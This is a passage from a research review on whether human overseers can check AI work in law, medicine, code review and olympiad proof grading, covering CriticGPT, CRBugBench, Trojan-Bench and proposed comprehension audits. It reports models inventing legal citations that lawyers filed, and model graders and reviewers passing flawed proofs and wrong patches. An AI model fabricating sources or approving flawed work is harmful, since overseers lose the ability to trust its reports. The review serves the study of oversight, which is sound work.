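| Law, surgery and Lojban, web research (Recchia and colleagues) | 73% | 75% | 74% |
| Diagnosis (Brodeur and colleagues) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Patient care (Brodeur and colleagues) | 34% | 42% | 41% |
| Dermatology (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

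Neither laypeople nor physicians in these experiments beat the deference baseline on average, though probably for different reasons. In the diagnosis trial, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only two points, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which suggests that they ignored good advice or did not know how to ask for it. Chanda's physicians saw a finished answer to every question and used it much more. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but again the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone.

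### Lawyers

It is harder to say how far current models outperform lawyers, because many tests of legal work have no comparable human score. The legal AI company Harvey has a benchmark of 1,251 legal matters, but *Parthenon Law* (2026) notes that no lawyers have completed it under controlled conditions. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) lists several other new benchmarks, including ContractBench, which scores models on 350 contract-review tasks against the edits of five attorneys. This measures how closely a model matches those attorneys, so it could not show that a model was better than them. *Judge AI* (2026) objects that studies with human participants often use research assistants or students, and that it is unclear how they compare with experienced legal decision-makers.

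The direct comparisons are older, and their results are mixed. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) found that models did about as well as a human expert on every task except legal research, where they invented material. *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (Khera, Alamian and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on parts of the exam for European patent attorneys. None reached the 90% accuracy that the researchers took as the professional standard.

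*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the Polish exam for members of the board that hears appeals over public contracts. In the written test, every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, yet the examiners found the style and language exceptionally good. Such answers are dangerous for a non-expert overseer, who can judge the style of a legal opinion but usually can't judge whether it cites the right provision. Experts may also be misled, since the patent specialists in Khera's study valued clarity and legal reasoning above whether the answer was correct.

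These models are at least a year old, and their successors have probably improved a good deal, but nobody can measure the gap without new scores from practising lawyers on the same work. This matters less for experiments with lay overseers, because a model only needs to answer legal questions better than they do.

Court records offer some evidence on whether lawyers catch models' errors. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports more than 400 court cases worldwide involving citations or statutes that AI tools had made up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes, among others, a King's Counsel (a senior barrister) who apologised to the Supreme Court of Victoria for citing non-existent judgments in a murder case. In early cases, lawyers repeatedly told the courts that they had not known AI could fabricate information, or that they had thought it was equivalent to a legal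 database.

The lawyers who filed invented citations could have looked up whether the judgments existed, as any lawyer can, but didn't. This fits automation bias better than an evaluation gap. We also can't infer from these cases how often lawyers miss such errors, because nobody counts the invented citations that lawyers remove before filing.

### Legal questions without an agreed answer

Recchia's team could score every participant because experts had agreed on the right answers. But much legal work involves questions on which competent lawyers disagree. *The Risks of Generative Interpretation* (Scher, 2025) examines a proposal that judges use language models to find a word's ordinary meaning when dictionaries don't settle it. It also tests whether GPT-4 Turbo can detect ambiguity in a legal text.

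Legal questions on which lawyers disagree leave an oversight experiment without ground truth. Researchers can avoid them, as Recchia's team did, but then they learn only how people oversee a model on settled law. They can score answers by agreement with a panel of lawyers, but a good argument for the minority view would count as a mistake. Or they could record how the panel divided and test whether the overseer recognises that the question is open. This would test whether the overseer believes a model that presents one side of a real dispute as settled law, an error that can't be recorded with a two-choice answer key.

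## Reviewing code changes and large codebases

Code usually has firmer ground truth than a contested point of law, because anyone can show that a program is wrong by finding an input that makes it fail. But nobody knows how many bugs a real program contains, so a reviewer who reports three may have found all of them or a small fraction. To score reviewers, researchers either plant bugs or search a project's history for bugs that developers eventually found.

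### CriticGPT and planted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. CriticGPT was trained to write critiques of answers that contained code, quoting passages and explaining what was wrong with each.

Training the critic required code with known faults. Contractors supplied it by sabotaging ChatGPT's work:

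1. They took an answer containing code and edited in subtle bugs.
2. They described each bug as if they had found it during a review.
3. They checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this.
4. They rated four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from their own descriptions.

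The researchers then used these ratings to train the critic with RLHF.

Without a planted bug, contractors would have had to judge obscure claims about the code unaided, and could not have known what a critique had missed. They agreed with each other more when they had a bug description to refer to. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

Contractors also wrote critiques for comparison. They came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, so they were real overseers. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about fifty minutes on each review, and could run the code and consult manuals. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. For bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and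 a contractor had already noticed, they preferred the models' critiques 63% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues attributed this natural evaluation gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to their patchy knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They also thought some programmers could surely beat the models.

Step 3 made the test harder for the models by removing some of the bugs they found easy, while no similar step removed bugs that people found easy. However, the planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than ChatGPT's own mistakes, so the models' lead was probably smaller on everyday errors.

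CriticGPT also reported imaginary or trivial problems, much more often than the contractors did but less often than ChatGPT. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and selecting one with a formula that rewarded length more or less heavily. They didn't know which balance would be best for training, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole process at each setting.

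Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique mainly filtered it, often deleting some of its comments and less often adding their own. The resulting critiques were much more comprehensive than those the contractors wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques but more than the contractors' own. For a given rate of false claims, contractors working with CriticGPT caught more bugs than CriticGPT alone, a better result than in most of the legal and medical experiments. A comment about a particular line of code is easier to check than a legal argument because the contractor can run the line.

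The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, other contractors read the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and reading a criticism may have made contractors harsher.

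All of this work used short pieces of code that reviewers could assess without looking through other files. The researchers also assumed, but did not test, that ratings made with a critic's help would train a better model.

### CRBugBench and bugs from project histories

Developers usually propose a change to a codebase as a pull request, which colleagues review before merging. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used old pull requests from 98 popular open-source projects to build CRBugBench, a set of 1,000 bugs for testing AI reviewers. The original reviewers caught half of these bugs before the change was merged and missed the other half, which were found after the merge.

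For each bug that got through, the researchers had to find the change that introduced it. They took the lines that the fix deleted or altered and looked up which earlier change had last touched each one. They treated the change that accounted for the largest share of those lines as the likely source. This method can wrongly pick out a change that only tidied the code after the bug appeared, so a language model checked each case and rejected over a third of them. The researchers then inspected 40 finished tasks of both kinds and judged 37 to be valid.

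Each AI reviewer received the project as it stood at the time, without any later history. Its instructions did not mention a bug. It could search and run the code, and it listed problems in order of severity. Three language models then voted on whether any of the first five problems listed matched the known bug.

| | Bugs reviewers caught | Bugs reviewers missed | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
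| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Human reviewers | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Human reviewers and Opus 5, findings combined | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

Opus 5 did best of the ten models tested. Each of its reviews took about ten minutes and cost about $3. It improved on Opus 4.6, which is only five months older.

Part of that improvement came with longer reviews. Opus 4.6 made just over two comments per change and Opus 5 about six. If we count only the first comment, detection rose from 36% to 42%, a gain of six points instead of 24. More comments may reflect a more thorough search, but they also give a model more chances to identify the known bug, and the benchmark doesn't penalise false comments.

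The researchers also built 800 tasks from two private codebases at one large company. Detection fell by up to 25.5% on these tasks. In the public projects, 46.1% of bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 22.8% in the private ones, and that difference explained about a fifth of the drop. Training data may explain another part, since models could have seen some of the public bugs and fixes but not the private code.

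### Why the human score is not a measure of skill

Human reviewers scored 50% because the researchers chose 500 bugs that reviewers had caught and 500 that they had missed, so the gap between that score and Opus 5's 71.9% doesn't show that the model is the better reviewer. With 800 caught and 200 missed, human reviewers would have scored 80% and Opus 5 about 77%. The combined score of 82.1% depends on the same choice, because it counts all the bugs that reviewers caught plus the 64.2% of missed bugs that Opus 5 found.

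Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the 50% follows from how they built the benchmark. They add that, while collecting the data, they found nearly equal numbers of bugs caught before and after merging. This gives the even split some support, but the counts depend on how they sampled and filtered each kind of bug. The counts also leave out bugs that nobody has found yet, all of which reviewers missed.

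Nor do we know how hard the original reviewers tried. Some may have studied a change for an hour and others may have glanced at it between meetings. A fair comparison would give people and models the same changes under known conditions, with

- bugs chosen without regard to whether a reviewer once caught them
- some changes with no known bug, to show how often each reviewer raises a false alarm
- a record of reviewers' time, tools and familiarity with the codebase
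- the same limit on the number of comments
- developers who judge every comment without knowing who wrote it, since a comment that doesn't match the known bug may have found another one.

Nobody can be certain that a change is free of bugs without a machine-checked proof, so even the false-alarm rate would be an estimate. The comparison still has to include it, because a reviewer who objected to every line would catch every bug without being useful.

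Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted how often AI reviewers accepted wrong patches (small code changes) and rejected correct ones. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 passed the usual tests, but by stricter standards 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Each model reviewed every patch at three levels of effort, accepting or rejecting it each time.

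Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers rejected 27 of 315 correct patches (9%) but accepted 290 of 495 wrong ones (59%). The best combination, Opus 5.5 at high effort, still accepted 45% of the wrong patches. By the researchers' count, about 17% of Django patches that pass the usual tests are wrong. If these reviewers screened such patches at their average error rates, about 11% of the accepted patches would still be wrong. The reviewers' more common error, approving a wrong answer, is also the more damaging one in training, as Elasky and colleagues argued.

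The labels are debatable. For 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the stricter test may check for something that the original request did not include, so accepting the patch may have been reasonable. The lead researcher works for a company that makes an AI review tool, but these results do little to promote it. The experiment included no human reviewers, so it can't show whether models or people review code better.

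### What reviewers do with a model's review

People who oversee code will increasingly have a model's review to read alongside the change. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how such a review affects developers' own reviews. They recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience and planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs (75 to 528 lines) that required no specialist knowledge. The developers produced 72 reviews, either working alone, starting from a review by GPT-4, or starting from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but presented it as a model's work.

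Reviews that started from GPT-4's comments listed an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for reviews without them. Yet developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues with or without GPT-4's help. The extra issues were mostly minor. On a three-point severity scale, two outside developers rated the planted issues at 2.2 and the other issues from GPT-4's comments at 1.6. GPT-4 also missed some serious issues, such as a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

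The planted issues were serious only in a relative sense. Most made the code harder to maintain, for example through duplication or misleading documentation, but did not make it fail.

GPT-4's own reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so there was no evaluation gap in the model's favour. A slightly weaker reviewer can still help. If the developers had found half the issues by themselves, and GPT-4 had found its issues independently, the two together would have covered about 71%. Some overlap is inevitable, but the developers found very few planted issues that GPT-4 hadn't already listed, which suggests that reading its list made them search less.

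Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines of code in total, while those who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371, mostly lines that GPT-4 had picked out. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing a model's review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments. Reviewers would then search the code independently, although they would still need time to evaluate the model's comments afterwards.

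Even a perfect review saved no time, since developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They kept essentially every comment in the perfect review and 89% of GPT-4's. Most of GPT-4's comments were valid, if minor, so this doesn't show that developers accepted false ones. Testing that would have required a review with planted errors.

GPT-4 is old, and a current model would presumably find many more of the planted issues. Developers would then catch more issues by keeping its comments, but if they still searched less, they would be as likely as before to overlook the issues it missed. The study would be easy to repeat because its materials are public, but for the same reason the programs may be in newer models' training data.

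People also review code differently when they believe a model wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. Labels marked some passages as the work of an AI tool, although people had written all of the code. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. But their eyes moved in jumps of the same length, which the researchers take to mean that they read no more thoroughly. Fourteen of the 32 used the prompt printed with the label, and some treated it as a requirement to check the code against. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't score whether anyone found them, so we can't tell whether the extra time helped.

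Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, found a bias against models. They asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for a security flaw, four times. Models had written every fix. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two, and let them choose again. Most ignored this information, but some switched to the fix they now believed was human, and a few said this was why. By contrast, participants in the legal and medical experiments had mostly erred by trusting the model too much. Distrusting models on principle doesn't help a reviewer tell good code from bad, and leads them to reject correct work as well as faulty work.

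### Volume, context and skill

A reviewer may miss a bug in a large codebase because there is too much code to read, or because the bug depends on other parts of the system that the reviewer doesn't know or can't keep in mind. The reviewer may also read everything relevant and still not see what is wrong, which is the only one of the three cases that is a gap in skill.

The economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. Woodruff (2026) reports their main results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After firms adopted AI coding agents, engineers produced 44% more lines of code and 35.7% more pull requests, but completed only about 14% more of the tasks on their lists, a borderline result. Pull requests took 56.1% longer to go from submission to approval. They waited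 longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer.

The firms mostly responded by reviewing more. Comments per change rose by 38.6%, and the economists estimate that labour spent on review grew by 43.4% while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. Reported bugs did not change significantly. This is evidence that human oversight can remain effective when volume increases moderately, if employers pay for the extra review. But as Woodruff points out, firms that buy software to monitor their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and bug reports are a poor guide to serious failures.

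*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examines pull requests in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor increased the amount of code they submitted by 183%. Human comments per line fell to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for other changes. Some of those other changes probably involved AI too, since the researchers could detect only use that left a trace.

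The projects and measures differ from those in the study of 655 firms, and those firms moved staff into review, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. A fall in comments might also mean that the code improved or that automated reviewers raised problems first. Benign explanations are less plausible for changes that no human reviewed. Fewer than 30% of changes from the accounts that submitted the most code, often with automation, received any human review. For changes by other contributors without signs of AI use, the figure stayed at about 80%.

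Several other studies suggest that the pressure on reviewers will continue:

- *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* estimates that three generations of AI tools together raised developers' saved code changes by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50%.
- Pull requests from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code were about eight times the median size of those from people and other agents, according to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026). In popular projects, changes written by agents contained signs of security problems no more often than people's did.
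- He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, study a company that has been committed since mid-2025 to doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

A reviewer with too many code changes to read might judge each one correctly given enough time, so volume alone doesn't make a model the better judge. Bowman's participants, who had five minutes for a long story, were in much the same position. Using a time limit to create a gap between model and overseer is therefore less artificial in code review than it might seem, but a method that helps hurried experts may not help people who would miss the bug even with more time.

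At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, which suggests that reviewers depend heavily on knowing the system. A firm can't quickly hire more such reviewers, because new hires have to learn the code first.

Models can read far more code than a person in the same time, but CRBugBench gives only limited evidence that this helps them find bugs that depend on context. The odds that a model caught a bug were 2.6 times higher when the bug was visible in the changed lines than when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. The models also did worse on the private codebases, which contained over 100,000 source files on average, against about 3,000 in the public projects. Size alone may not be the reason, since larger public projects were not significantly harder once the researchers adjusted for the size of the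 change and other factors.

The models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but described the actual bug in only 56.2%, so finding the right file was not the main problem. They ran code in only 8% of their steps. In one case, every model approved a condition that contradicted both a comment in the code and the description of the change. A developer who had worked on that system might have noticed the error, or might have believed the comment too. Nobody has tested such developers and current models on the same changes, so we don't know which do better when context matters.

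The best evidence that models review code more skillfully than humans would be old flaws that models found in code experts had already examined closely. The 500 bugs in CRBugBench, which got past reviewers, come close to this. Opus 5 found 64.2% of them by reviewing the changes that introduced them, without a bug report. The original reviewers saw the same changes, so an assistant like Opus 5 could have told them about many of the bugs they missed.

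But the result doesn't show that they were unable to see the bugs. Some may have been short of time, and the model may have caught some bugs because they were in its training data. The planted-bug experiments are more informative because reviewers had little code to read and enough time. CriticGPT's contractors still missed many bugs that the models caught, partly because the contractors didn't know the libraries involved. Tufano's developers missed about half the planted issues in programs short enough to read in one sitting. GPT-4 missed slightly more, so that study shows only that reviewers have limits and that there could be an evaluation gap between them and a more capable model.

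Researchers could separate the three causes by comparing three groups of reviewers. The first would review a change under normal working conditions, the second would have unlimited time, and the third would have both unlimited time and a thorough introduction to the surrounding code. Bugs that the third group missed and a model could demonstrate would point to a gap in skill. The right remedy depends on the cause. Sorting changes by risk would help reviewers who have too many of them, and a guide to the surrounding code would help those who lack context. Reviewers who can't recognise the bug would gain little from either and would need something closer to CriticGPT or debate.

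### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that AI could produce more output than humans can oversee long before any of it is beyond expert understanding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and the paper quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper proposes that AI companies regularly test whether their staff understand what they have approved.

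In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it without telling the staff responsible, then question those staff at short notice in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. The staff must explain the design, how the software behaves, what they found and why they made their main decisions. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. At least one of them must adequately explain each important aspect. They don't have to explain why the AI model itself behaves as it does, because no one in the field could.

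If the group fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until its staff have fixed the problem. Repeated failures lead to stricter measures, including withdrawing earlier releases. Individuals face no penalty, so that they have less reason to hide problems.

The audits need not cover everything. If a fraction *f* of a company's projects would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

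1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that auditors always recognise them.

No company has yet tried the idea. The auditors would need to be as expert as the people they question, and few such people work outside the leading companies. They would also need months of access to internal systems, and might depend for income on the companies they audit. Competition could lead companies to weaken the standard.

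Audits would help most with problems of volume and context, because people who never read the code, or read it without learning how it fits into the system, would struggle to explain it. Audits would help less with gaps in skill, because a developer can explain a program fluently and mostly accurately and still miss the bug in it. If the developer relied on a misleading comment, like the one that fooled every model in CRBugBench, the explanation may sound right to auditors who have read the same comment. Auditors would therefore have to test some of the claims by running the code.

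The proposal could also be useful in oversight experiments, which usually measure only whether people reach the right verdict. Questioning reviewers afterwards, without access to the model, would help show whether they had understood the code or just accepted the model's assessment.

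## Checking competition mathematics proofs

A solution to an olympiad problem is self-contained and short enough to read in one sitting, so a backlog or an unfamiliar codebase can't explain why a grader missed an error. This makes competition proofs useful for finding gaps in skill. Models now write these proofs better than nearly everyone who might check them, but there is much less evidence on whether models also grade them better.

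### From 35 points to 42

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for students under 20. Contestants get three problems in each of two 4.5-hour sessions. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42.

In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points at the maths Olympiad, as Chen reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). They solved five of the six problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language, which a formal proof checker can't verify directly. Google DeepMind called its result official in the title of its announcement. Chen does not say who graded OpenAI's proofs.

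The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social media company RedNote, announced perfect scores at the IMO in July 2026. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) quotes RedNote as saying that it had sent its model's solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight system from Nvidia whose proofs were marked by official graders and scored 30, one point above the gold-medal cutoff.

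Anthropic graded Claude Opus 5's solutions itself. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each problem without tools. For each problem, another model drew up a marking scheme, which Anthropic checked against published solutions. Three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview) then independently graded all 24 solutions, and each model passed all of them. Human experts graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each one 7 out of 7.

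The experts' grades are good evidence that Opus 5 earned its 42 points, but weak evidence that the three models can grade. The models passed every proof, and the experts found no errors in the six they read, so we don't know whether the models would have noticed a flawed proof.

The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives results for five models on the same six problems, all of which Claude Fable 5 solved. For each proof, a model other than its author wrote an audit, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The medallists therefore saw a model's verdict, as did the participants in several of the legal and medical experiments. Past medallists are probably harder to sway than those participants, but the report would be stronger if they had graded some proofs without the audits.

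Only seven of the 666 contestants at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad earned the full 42 points, and contestants are among the strongest young mathematicians in their countries. The contractors and professionals who usually oversee models would presumably score close to zero, so the performance gap between models and overseers is probably far wider in competition mathematics than in diagnosis or code review.

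### How graders mark a proof

Olympiad graders work from a marking scheme, which lists the steps a solution needs and the points each step earns. A scheme usually covers the one or two most common approaches (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*). Most solutions get either 5 to 7 points, because the proof essentially works, or 0 to 2, because it doesn't. Graders can disagree about whether a step needed more justification, but their marks are usually close.

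In one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), contestants must prove that, for any positive integers *k* and *d*, every digit of *n<sup>k</sup>* in base 2*n* is greater than *d* whenever *n* is odd and large enough. The marking scheme gives the first point for finding a formula for each digit. Later steps build on that formula, so a contestant who gets it wrong can lose several points.

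Counting how often two graders give the same mark is a crude way to measure their agreement, because a 6 against a 7 counts as badly as a 0 against a 7. Researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa instead:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two graders' marks) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing every mark from one grader with every mark from the other, regardless of which proofs the marks were for. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

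Suppose three graders mark four proofs:

| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proof 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Proof 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Proof 4 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

B and C each match A exactly on two proofs. The average squared difference between A and B is 0.5, compared with 21.5 expected by chance, so their kappa is 1 − 0.5/21.5 = 0.98. Between A and C, the average squared difference is 12.5, compared with 23 expected by chance, and kappa falls to 0.46 because C gave full marks to a worthless proof. A grader who gave every proof a 7 would get a kappa of 0, even if most of the proofs deserved a 7.

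### Trojan-Bench

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* to compare models with expert graders. They started from correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. For each new proof, they picked a target grade at random and planted errors that should lower the proof to that grade. The most common errors were gaps in the logic, followed by theorems applied where they don't hold. Two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs, which the researchers call Trojan-Bench.

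The kappa between the experts' marks was 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58% of the proofs and were within one point of each other on 85%.

The researchers then tested 16 models, four of them in two modes, which they count as 20:

- GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI
- Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic
- DeepSeek V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro
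- Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI
- Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B from Alibaba
- two sizes of Prometheus 2, an open model built for evaluating other models' answers.

None of the models agreed with the expert grades as well as the experts agreed with each other. The table gives the average kappa for a single grading by each of nine of the models. The last column shows the average number of excess points each model gave when it had the reference solution and marking scheme.

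| | Kappa with solution and scheme | Kappa without either | Points over |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (reasoning mode) | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.34 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (better of two modes) | 0.51 | 0.50 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | +1.9 |
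| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | +1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 | +3.1 |

Taking the most common of 16 gradings helped a little, but the models stayed below 0.70 with the reference solution and scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. A grader without a reference solution has to work out what a correct proof would look like before judging the one submitted. Some models, though, did better without the reference solution and scheme. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models such as GPT-5-mini often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up.

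All but one of the models in the table were too generous, which is the more damaging kind of error in training.

The experts' lead is less certain than the table suggests. DeepSeek V4-Flash reached 0.66 with majority voting and a different prompt, and with only 48 proofs on six problems, chance could explain the gap between that and the experts' 0.76. The research team also wrote all the flawed proofs, so its graders may have known what kinds of error to expect. The experts graded with a scheme, so it is unfair to the models to compare them without one, where the experts' lead looks much larger.

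A bigger limitation is that the list includes none of the systems that scored 42 in 2026. Trojan-Bench shows that models available by the spring of 2026 graded somewhat worse than experts. Opus 5 and Fable 5 would presumably grade better, but how much better is unknown.

### Making the case for every grade

Ospanov and colleagues also tried to improve the models' grading without retraining them. In their method, MABGrader, a model writes a justification for each of the eight possible grades. The same model then rates how fair each justification is. An algorithm decides which grade to examine next, returning most often to those with high ratings so far.

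With the reference solution and scheme, MABGrader raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.46 under majority voting to 0.63, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.41 to 0.57. DeepSeek V4-Flash's stayed at 0.66. The method resembles debate in that the judge reads arguments for competing verdicts, but here the judge is no weaker than the debaters. Researchers could test oversight by giving the same arguments to a person or a smaller model.

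Such tests need many flawed proofs with known grades, and experts take a long time to write them. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in proofs to match a target grade, then criticise and revise its own work. Experts' grades for 50 of these proofs agreed with the targets at a kappa of 0.78, about the same as the agreement between the two experts on the proofs written by hand. The machine-made proofs were slightly easier for models to grade.

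### ProofAutoGrader and its failures

Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported much higher agreement between a model and human graders. Their ProofAutoGrader is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that includes the problem, a reference solution and grading guidelines. They ran it on 840 solutions by 14 public models and compared the average score it gave each model with the experts' average. The correlation was 0.96 on an easier set of 30 problems and 0.93 on a harder set, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Among 170 of the company's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87 on the harder set.

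These figures show that ProofAutoGrader can rank models. They are much weaker evidence that its grade for any single proof is correct, because errors in both directions cancel out when averaged over 30 problems. Correlation also doesn't detect consistent overgrading. A grader that added two points to every model's average would still have a perfect correlation.

Luong and colleagues also tested models on individual proofs. Each model had to classify 1,000 solutions as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect, without a reference solution or guidelines. The four categories were roughly equal in size, so guessing would have been right about 25% of the time. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o3, was right 54% of the time. These models date from 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

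The researchers describe three recurring problems with ProofAutoGrader. It tends to give too many points, sometimes misses serious logical errors, and can be too harsh on unusual solutions.

In one case, a solution established that A ≥ B and A ≥ C, then concluded that B ≥ C. This doesn't follow, because 10 is larger than both 3 and 8, but 3 is not larger than 8. The mistake is easy to overlook among long algebraic expressions, although anyone could see it once it was pointed out.

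Another solution used an approach not covered by the reference solution or the guidelines. Its main lemma was false as written because it left out a condition, but the proof followed immediately once that condition was added. The human grader gave it 6 points, while ProofAutoGrader marked the whole solution wrong. Such failures could become more common as models get better at finding unexpected proofs, since a reference solution is least useful for grading those.

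Luong and colleagues recommend using ProofAutoGrader alongside human graders, and relied on experts for their own main results.

### When several models agree

Developers often try to make model graders more reliable by using several of them. In Nvidia's system, two Nemotron models each graded every candidate proof eight times, without a reference solution. The system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 gradings.

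Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule on 300 proofs. It accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring full marks in only 12 of the 16 gradings raised the share of incorrect proofs accepted to 25.4% and lowered the share of correct proofs rejected to 30.9%. They preferred the strict rule because accepting an incorrect proof ended the search for a better one, whereas rejecting a correct proof only delayed the search.

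In this test, a proof counted as "correct" if three other models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) had given it full marks. The percentages therefore measure agreement between two groups of models, which could both be wrong about the same proof.

Both groups of models put the Nvidia system's IMO total at roughly 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the graders awarded one point each. The discrepancy is small, and so is the sample of six proofs, but both groups were too generous on the same two problems, and Moshkov and colleagues think the models shared a blind spot.

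Grading failed more clearly on a practice problem. Three Nemotron models each graded one proof eight times and gave it full marks every time, although a counterexample disproves its conclusion. Asking the same models again probably would not have helped. The three models from other companies gave the proof 0, so a more varied panel can catch some of these errors.

The same problem of overlapping mistakes limits teams of people and models. It may also have affected the grading of the 18 Opus 5 solutions that no person graded, since two of the three models on that panel came from Anthropic. But the panel had marking schemes, which the Nemotron models lacked.

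### Why final answers are a poor test

Many mathematics benchmarks require only a final answer, such as a number or a formula. They are easy to score but provide little evidence of whether an overseer can check a proof.

One problem in the collection by Luong and colleagues asks for every strictly increasing function *g* that takes all real values and satisfies

*g*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*x*) + 20*x*.

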